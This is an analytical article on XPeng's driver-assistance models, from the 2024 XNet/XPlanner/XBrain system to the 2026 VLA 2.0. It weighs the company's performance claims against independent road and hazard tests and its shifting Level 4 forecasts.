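XPlanner can choose well only if the scene description contains what matters for the decision, including some information that isn't geometric. At many Chinese junctions, turning cars may wait in a painted turn-waiting zone beyond the stop line, which they may enter only during certain phases of the lights. A tidal lane changes direction with the time of day but keeps the same position and width, so a geometrically perfect map would not show which way traffic may flow. A bus lane may be open to cars except during the hours printed on a sign.

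XPENG said XBrain allowed the driving system to recognise turn-waiting zones, tidal lanes, other special lanes and the text on road signs. It also said XBrain helped the system handle complex and unknown situations better and understand "behavioral commands such as stop and go, fast and slow". XPENG did not explain whether XBrain detected these commands in the scene, such as a police officer's signal, or issued them to the planner.

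XPeng never published XBrain's size or speed, whether it ran in the car, or how its output reached XPlanner. Speed matters because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If an answer took four seconds, a car travelling at 36 km/h would cover the 40 metres to the van in that time. A model in a data centre would also depend on a mobile connection. XBrain might have been used mainly in development, for example to label unusual scenes for XPlanner's training, although XPeng's description suggests it was part of the working system.

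Linking language reasoning to the planner is itself a research problem. "The van is parked, pass when clear" is useful to a person, but the car needs positions in metres and a speed for each moment. In *DriveVLM*, the system scored 0.71 out of 1 for describing the study's own set of difficult scenes, but 0.37 for choosing the right sequence of actions. *ORION* (2025), a paper from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Xiaomi's car division, still treated the gap between language reasoning and numerical trajectories as an open problem.

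### Li Auto's more detailed design

In July 2024, less than two months after XPeng's launch, Li Auto presented a comparable system and disclosed much more about it. A fast driving network converted sensor data into a trajectory, and a separate vision-language model handled situations that required interpretation. KrASIA's *Li Auto advances in self-driving tech* compared XBrain's abilities with those of the vision-language model, which could also recognise tidal lanes and suggest slowing from 40 to 32 km/h when it detected a pothole.

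The driving network had more than 300 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and ran over ten times a second. The language model had 2.2 billion and ran three or four times a second. Li Auto's engineers had cut its response time from 4.1 seconds to 0.3. A car at 36 km/h travels three metres in 0.3 seconds. Both models ran continuously, and the driving network frequently queried the language model for recommendations.

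Tian and colleagues describe one way to make that connection in their research version. The language model writes out a rough trajectory, W_slow, and a faster planner refines it:

W_fast = Planner(W_slow, f)

Here f stands for other features of the scene. If the planner uses optimisation, its search starts from W_slow. If the planner is a neural network, it takes W_slow as an additional input. For the van, the language model might propose a path in which the car waits and then passes, and the planner would adjust that path many times as the oncoming car approached. In tests on nuScenes, adding the language model to VAD reduced the average distance from the human path from 0.37 to 0.31 metres and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.10%.

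Tian and colleagues also put the system in a car with two Orin-X chips, one for the driving network and one for the language model, which took 0.41 seconds on average. XPeng's G9 had the same pair of chips, so XPeng could technically have run a small language model in the car, but it is unclear whether it did. In July 2024, Li Auto's Lang claimed that his company was the first to run a vision-language model on in-car chips, according to Gabriella's *Li Auto sets up dedicated unit for end-to-end smart driving*. A competitor's claim to be first is weak evidence, but if he was right, XBrain either ran elsewhere or was a different type of model, perhaps one that received text instead of images.

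Li Auto was open about its system but did not get it to customers earlier. In July 2024, only early testers could use the two-model version, while ordinary owners received a segmented one. Li Auto later delivered the full system through a software update, according to SMM's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA*.

How much language models help is also disputed. KrASIA's *China's automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving* argues that driver assistance depends mainly on spatial perception, and that language reasoning can take computing power away from it. XPeng removed the language step from the driving model it launched in March 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng to Achieve Fully Autonomous Driving in One to Three Years*.

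### Training data and distillation

XPeng disclosed more about the scale of its training than about the models. In May 2024 it cited over one billion kilometres of "video training", 6.46 million kilometres of road tests and 216 million kilometres of simulation, and said it could produce a new version of the model every two days. It planned to spend an additional 720 million yuan (about $100 million) a year on computing power for training.

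He Xiaopeng said the learned model's early results were "completely unusable". A hand-written program for turning right would handle a good share of ordinary cases from the start, but the model handled almost none for a long time. He said that with enough data it then far surpassed the old software in simulation, but he gave no scores for either.

By December 2024 XPeng was citing a different measure, 20 million one-minute clips, or about 333,000 hours of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, the clips would cover ten million kilometres, a hundredth of the billion kilometres claimed in May. The two figures therefore can't describe the same kind of data. For the May figure, XPeng may have counted all the driving from which it selected its recordings, or counted the same recordings each time it used them in training.

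XPeng also said that it trained a model in the cloud over 80 times the size of the one in the car and then distilled it. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to reproduce a large "teacher" model's outputs on many scenes. A recording of the van shows only that one driver waited, while the teacher might assign 70% to waiting and 30% to passing, which gives the student more information. XPeng did not publish the size of either model. If the car's model were as large as Li Auto's driving network, the teacher would have about 24 billion parameters.

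The method lets a car benefit from a model that its chips could not run, and Nvidia uses its Alpamayo model as a teacher in the same way, according to 42HOW. But the student can copy the teacher's mistakes, and a much smaller model usually loses some ability. XPeng did not report how much of the teacher's performance the student retained.

### Was it end-to-end?

The three separately named parts suggest a segmented design, and XPeng's April 2024 announcement also referred to perception and planning models separately. In its interview with Li Auto's engineers, KrASIA described Li Auto's domestic rivals as using a segmented approach, which matches its earlier classification of XPeng. Separately named parts can still be trained together, as in the research system UniAD, but XPeng did not claim in May 2024 to have done this.

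Jia Peng, who led Li Auto's driving technology, said that moving from a segmented to a one-stage system meant scrapping the established approach and combining perception and planning teams with different backgrounds. XPeng reorganised its driving department in August 2024 with an emphasis on end-to-end models, according to S&P Global's *XPeng Motors restructures for enhanced intelligent driving technology*.

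In December 2024, 36Kr reported that XPeng had upgraded to a one-stage design. This could mean that a single network had replaced XNet and XPlanner, or that XPeng had kept both and started training them together. It could also refer to a one-stage model in the cloud, which XPeng could distill into a car model with a different structure.

XPeng describes its system as "photon in, control out", meaning that light enters the cameras and commands for steering, braking and acceleration come out. This doesn't settle the question, because the same is true of a chain of separate networks and even of the old modular software. The description also omits the controller that He Xiaopeng considered indispensable. KrASIA reported in July 2024 that even China's most advanced end-to-end systems still used hand-written rules for the final control step.

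A system can still be called "end-to-end" if its rules only check a finished path, because the network learns the whole mapping from image to trajectory. The term is harder to justify if the rules regularly reshape the path. He Xiaopeng said that the controller also had to compensate for the model's shortcomings, which suggests that it did more than reject dangerous paths. On this evidence, the May 2024 system was end-to-end only in the looser, segmented sense. The December system may have been one-stage, but confirming that would require details XPeng has not published: whether training used errors in the planned path to correct the layers that process the images, and how much the hand-written controller changed the path before the car moved.

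## What the company promised and how it turned out

XPeng disclosed little about the design of its system, but in its May 2024 launch announcement it said that XPlanner reduced driving jerks by 50%, improper stops by 40% and passive takeovers by 60%. It also said that the three models together improved driving ability "by two times". The company promised a further 30-fold improvement within 18 months and XNGP on all roads in China by the third quarter of 2024. It expected that by 2025 its city driving would rival its motorway driving and customers would have an "L4-level" experience.

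XPeng published its performance figures without saying which older software it used for comparison, what roads and distance the tests covered, or what counted as a jerk or an improper stop. The size of the overall gain is also unclear. The announcement described an increase "by two times", which many readers take to mean a doubling, while Wei reported that driving ability would probably triple. Both versions may come from the same statement, because an increase by two times literally gives three times the original. He Xiaopeng also told Wei to expect a 10- to 30-fold improvement in 12 to 18 months, while the announcement gave only the 30-fold figure.

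### What the figures would mean

In October 2022 XPeng reported 0.6 passive takeovers per 100 kilometres for the city driving system in its P5 saloon, according to 42how. A 60% cut would lower that rate to 0.24, increasing the average distance between takeovers from 167 kilometres to 417. This is only an illustration, because the P5 relied on HD maps and XPeng gave no takeover rate for 2024. Software that drives without such maps on many more roads might have started from a much worse rate. If it started at five takeovers per 100 kilometres, a 60% cut would increase the average distance from 20 kilometres to 50.

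The 30-fold promise implies a very fast rate of improvement. If T is the number of months in which ability doubles, then

2^(18/T) = 30

and T is about 3.7 months. At XPeng's claimed pace of a new version every two days, each of about 274 versions would have to be about 1.25% better than the last. If "30 times better" meant 30 times fewer forced takeovers, one every 417 kilometres would become one every 12,500 by November 2025. XPeng did not say which quantity it expected to improve 30-fold, so outsiders had no way to check the claim.

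### Coverage across China

According to 42HOW's *Is Xpeng ready to accelerate into the global market?*, XPeng aimed in October 2023 to offer its city driving function in 50 cities by the end of that year and on the main roads of cities nationwide in 2024. S&P Global's *Xpeng expands nationwide coverage of XNGP for China market* records one expansion to 27 more cities, including Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan, but that alone doesn't show whether XPeng reached 50 on time.

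The nationwide release came on 30 July 2024 with version 5.2.0 of XPeng's car operating system. XPENG (2024) announced that XNGP now worked without restrictions on cities, routes or road conditions. This met the third-quarter target, with some exceptions. Support for car park barriers and private campus roads was still planned for the fourth quarter, and automatic passage through motorway toll stations was available only in a public test version.

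Permission to use the software on a road does not show how well it drives there. He Xiaopeng made this distinction in October 2023, when 42HOW asked him about a competitor's plan to go nationwide. He said that getting a car on the road and moving was not hard, but driving well was. XPeng's slogan for the July release was that XNGP had gone from "available nationwide" to "highly usable nationwide". According to 环球网's *小鹏汽车OTA迭代比手机更快,AI天玑系统XOS 5.2.0版本全球推送* (2024), the software had been able to run anywhere in the country since early 2024, and XPeng then spent more than half a year on safety tests.

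XPENG said those tests covered 7.56 million kilometres in 2,595 cities and county-level areas, an average of about 2,900 kilometres in each. At the illustrative rate of one forced takeover every 417 kilometres, each place would have had about seven. That distance is enough to reveal a junction where the car regularly fails, but not a fault that occurs once in 50,000 kilometres.

In the July announcement, XPENG also said it expected "safety interventions" and "efficiency interventions" to fall significantly by the end of 2025 or early 2026, presumably meaning forced takeovers and those made out of impatience. Ten weeks earlier, the company had claimed a 60% cut in passive takeovers. Both statements can be true, but together they suggest that takeovers were still frequent enough in July 2024 to put customers off.

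### Level 4 by 2025

XPeng promised an "L4-level" experience, which did not rule out supervision, but the press took "L4" in the strict sense. Caixin's *Self-Driving Cars Will Be on China's Roads by 2025, Says XPeng Boss* (2024) reported that the company was aiming for "full autonomous driving". Bork, a China consultant, wrote in All About Industries after the launch that XPeng's bet on AI was expensive and risky, and that its outcome was impossible to predict.

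XPeng had promised customers Level 4 driving but did not deliver it by the end of 2025. InsideEVs' *Xpeng Is Running Tesla's Playbook For World Domination* describes Level 2 driving, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, during rides in two XPeng cars near the company's Guangzhou headquarters that November. On 16 December XPeng confirmed that it had a licence to test Level 3 driving on designated motorways and expressways in Guangzhou (Monika, 2025). At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when it asks.

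On the weaker reading, XPeng promised a supervised car that feels driverless, and whether it delivered one is subjective. The InsideEVs reporter found the cars capable. For example, when a van blocked the parking space one car had chosen, the car picked another. But he judged the technology "not unique" among Chinese brands and recalled a Zeekr that had done something similar earlier that year with nobody inside.

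### Road tests and hazard tests

The broker Soochow Securities (东吴证券, 2026) has run the longest series of outside tests, road-testing XPeng's city driving since May 2024 and using a fixed Shanghai route since January 2025. In March 2025, its analyst 黄 compared systems from seven companies in Shanghai and Beijing on the range of situations they could handle, how often the driver took over, and comfort (黄, 2025, *2025年主流车企城市NOA试驾报告*). 黄 placed XPeng in the leading group with Huawei, Li Auto and Tesla, and described XPeng's driving as human-like and reasonable.

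Huang also warned that the results depended on subjective judgement, traffic on the day and how much the safety driver trusted the system. Trust can change the takeover count considerably. If the car approaches a parked van quickly, a nervous tester brakes at 20 metres and records a takeover, while a more trusting one waits and may record none.

In July 2025 the Chinese car site Dongchedi tested how cars react to sudden hazards. It worked with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025), and used closed sections of public roads because many navigation-based systems don't work on a test track. The first round put 36 cars through six motorway hazards, including a night-time construction site and a wild pig crossing the road. Keran's *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads* (2025) reported that XPeng's P7+,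 which has no lidar, failed all six. Tesla's Model X passed five.

A car with an even chance of passing each test would fail all six only about once in 64 attempts, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the P7+'s result. An XPeng G6 with lidar did better, passing three of the six according to TeslaMagz. Lidar may not be the reason, since the two cars may also have differed in their software, and Tesla achieved the best result without lidar.

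The city round had 26 cars and nine scenarios. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports 234 runs, so each car normally faced each scenario once. In the third scenario, two scooters stopped to let four child mannequins cross, and the mannequins ran out in front of the car. The P7+ was one of 11 cars that hit them. Some other cars detected them early and slowed before they moved. The city tests were in daylight and good weather, which should have suited a car that relies mainly on cameras.

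Dongchedi said its results covered specific scenarios, not the overall ability of the systems, according to Bridging News. This helps explain why XPeng did well with 黄 in March and badly with Dongchedi in July. An ordinary drive through Shanghai consists mostly of lane changes, queues and turns, and may not include a hazard such as a child running out from behind a scooter, so takeover counts mostly measure everyday competence. Hazard tests measure behaviour in the rare moments that cause serious accidents, but they include too few runs to give a reliable accident rate.

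No published independent test appears to evaluate the May 2024 combination of XNet, XPlanner and XBrain on its own. 黄 tested version 5.5.0 of XPeng's operating system, which was released after XPeng reportedly switched to a one-stage design in December 2024. Electrek and Keran identify the car in Dongchedi's tests but not its software version. In the September edition of 黄's *2025年主流车企城市NOA试驾报告* (2025), which covered ten companies, XPeng was still in the leading group but was using a newer chip and a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images, and in some designs language, to driving actions. 黄 also found the gaps between companies were narrowing.

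*XPENG G9* (2025), an assessment by the European safety body Euro NCAP, gave XPILOT Assist, the driver assistance on the European G9, an overall grade of "Good", with 71% for both assistance and safety backup. The system is meant only for motorways, and Euro NCAP noted that it did not adapt its speed for junctions, so the grade is not evidence about XNGP in Chinese cities. The assessment also suggests that XPeng was late with another target from October 2023, to bring its navigation-guided driving to Europe in 2024.

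### The second-generation VLA

XPeng presented its second-generation VLA, called VLA 2.0, on 2 March 2026 as the successor to its 2024 system. A New York University talk notice (NYU, 2025) describes its design as "Vision-Implicit Token-Action". The model represents camera footage as tokens, the small units of data it processes, without first turning the footage into words. It then converts these tokens directly into driving actions.

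In Mashable's *Why AI is key to XPENGs plans for self-driving cars* (2026), Liu Xianming, who heads XPeng's General Intelligence Center, described the company's earlier NGP as a traditional system with perception first and planning second. He called this "a very old paradigm" that could not generalise to enough situations, because engineers don't know in advance which problems will arise. The new model, which has billions of parameters, takes the camera input and learns to make the driving decision itself.

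Liu's description may conflict with the claims of 2024. If by "NGP" he meant the XNet and XPlanner system, XPeng's head of AI was describing its "end-to-end" model as traditional perception followed by planning, which supports the view that it was segmented. But his remark isn't conclusive, because XPeng has used the name NGP since before it had a neural planner, and Liu had a new product to promote.

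Liu also rejected hand-written rules more firmly than He Xiaopeng, who in 2024 had insisted on a "brake" and a "gatekeeper". In Cheng's *Xpeng reframes autonomous driving as AI deployment in the physical world*, Liu said that a company committed to AI "cannot carry over legacy heuristic rules". He was answering a question about how the model produces a trajectory, so he did not necessarily mean that the car has no separate safety check.

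In August 2026 XPeng announced a major update. According to 孙 (2026), in *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通*, the model now keeps information from the previous 30 seconds and predicts what may happen in the next six seconds. The longer memory could help the car tell a parked van from one waiting in a queue.

### Waiting for the new model

The notice for Liu's talk in December 2025 promised "all customer vehicles" the new model in the first quarter of 2026. XPeng missed this target. Gasgoo's *Behind the 22 Questions* (2026) reported that the rollout began on 19 March with the Ultra versions of the P7, G7 and X9. More Ultra cars were due in April, and a smaller, distilled model for the cheaper Max versions was due in the second half of the year. He Xiaopeng said that XPeng had built the Ultra version for Level 4 capabilities, while the Max version would offer Level 2 assistance.

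Computing power was the main obstacle. According to 黄, XPeng's own Turing chips provide 2,250 TOPS in its best-equipped cars, more than four times the 508 TOPS of two Orin-X chips. XPeng delivered the distilled model in September 2026 to Max cars with one Turing chip. Cars with two Orin-X chips, which many customers had when XPeng launched its end-to-end model, are due to receive it between December 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026). IT之家's *小鹏第二代VLA Lite蒸馏版12月开启双Orin-X车型首批推送* (2026) reported that the first group includes the 2024 P7+ Max.

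On 30 November XPeng explained how it fitted the model onto the older chips. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, describes a method with three main parts:

- XPeng distils a large image network into a small one, whose first layers detect edges and contours and compress the image, so the later, more expensive layers have less data to process.
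- A set of learned queries then collects the useful features from seven cameras and several moments in time. The queries can give more weight to a traffic light than to the sky, and they shorten the input to the language-model part, whose workload grows rapidly with input length.
- Engineers adapted the model and XPeng's own software for running it to the Orin-X, partly by using less precise numbers where possible and merging several calculation steps into one.

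XPeng says this makes the model up to 40 times faster. A conventional vision-language model takes several seconds per answer on an Orin-X. If it took four seconds, a 40-fold gain would cut that to a tenth of a second, and a car at 36 km/h would travel one metre before the model answered, instead of 40. The 40-fold figure is a maximum, so the typical gain may be smaller, and XPeng did not report how much driving ability the model lost in distillation.

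### How well the new model drives

XPeng's figures for the new model have the same weakness as those of 2024. The company claimed to be five times ahead of the industry, a figure Liu said came from internal tests. According to Gasgoo, competitors averaged four to six more takeovers than XPeng over the same period and on the same roads. That could be a fivefold gap, if competitors had five takeovers and XPeng had one, or only a 1.5-fold gap, if they had 15 and XPeng had ten.

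XPeng reported in November that takeovers per 100 kilometres on small roads had fallen by 28% since September with the distilled model, but again did not give the rate itself. It also said that the share of city driving done with assistance had risen by 30%. XPeng had earlier put the assisted share of mileage at over 50% in the full model's first month. These usage figures show that owners were willing to use the system, but they don't measure its safety. The share of over 50% is also hard to compare with the 63% that XPeng reported for the P5 in 2022, which counted only roads where the city function was available.

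Journalists who tried the system mostly reviewed it favourably. Electrek's *Xpeng VLA 2.0 test drive* reports 40 minutes in Beijing without a takeover, which would be 20 kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. A system with the P5's reported rate of 0.6 takeovers per 100 kilometres would cover that distance without a takeover almost nine times out of ten, so the drive doesn't show whether the new model is better than XPeng's 2022 system. Beijing's traffic does, however, make it a harder test than an average drive. Mashable's reporter, who travelled as XPeng's guest, found the car smooth and safe but recorded a couple of takeovers.

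Soochow Securities found that rule-based systems often got stuck waiting, while end-to-end systems reacted quickly and smoothly but sometimes needed the driver to take over for reasons testers could not explain. With VLA systems in general, takeovers tended to happen when the car chose the wrong branch of a fork just after a turn, or when someone suddenly emerged from a hidden spot. The P7+ hit Dongchedi's mannequins in a scenario similar to the second.

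Training the new model has been expensive. Liu told Electrek (2026) that AI training cost about 300 million yuan a month, or 3.6 billion a year. That is five times the additional 720 million a year for training that XPeng announced with the 2024 system. Liu believed that XPeng had caught up with version 13 of Tesla's driving software and could match version 14 before the end of the summer. He Xiaopeng had set a similar target the previous December. According to SelfDrivingCars360, he said he would approve a Chinese-style cafeteria for XPeng's Silicon Valley team if the VLA performed as well in China by 30 August 2026 as Tesla's version 14.2 did in Silicon Valley. Traffic in the two places is so different that even an honest comparison would be partly subjective.

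### Later forecasts and the Guangzhou permit

XPeng has moved its date for Level 4 several times:

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "L4-level" experience in China by 2025 | Level 2 in customers' cars at the end of 2025 |
| August 2025 | Production of Level 4 cars and robotaxi tests in 2026 | A robotaxi model and permits for road tests |
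| March 2026 | "Full autonomous driving" within one to three years | Due between March 2027 and March 2029 |

Shenzhen Daily's *Xpeng L4 self-driving cars to enter mass production in '26* (2025) reported the August 2025 forecast, which was narrower than the 2024 promise and came closer to being right. It covered producing capable vehicles and testing robotaxis in selected areas, not giving every customer a Level 4 experience. According to Caixin's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests as CEO Sees Full Autonomy* (2026), He Xiaopeng made the March 2026 forecast as XPeng announced its permit to test the robotaxi on public roads in Guangzhou. That forecast moved the date to between 14 months and just over three years after the end of 2025. Liu was more cautious about the current model. In the 36Kr interview that Cheng adapted for KrASIA, he said XPeng was not claiming it was "100% at Level 4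 yet".

In August 2026 Guangzhou allowed XPeng to test its robotaxi without a safety operator in the driver's seat. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the permit covers designated test roads of Levels 1, 2 and 3, which are classes of road, not levels of automation. The permit's Chinese name refers to "remote testing", so staff probably supervise the cars from elsewhere. The permit is the strongest outside evidence so far that XPeng is approaching Level 4 automation, because a public authority had to accept the risk of an empty driver's seat. But it covers only robotaxi tests on selected roads in one city, while XPeng's promise of May 2024 was about the cars it sells to the public.
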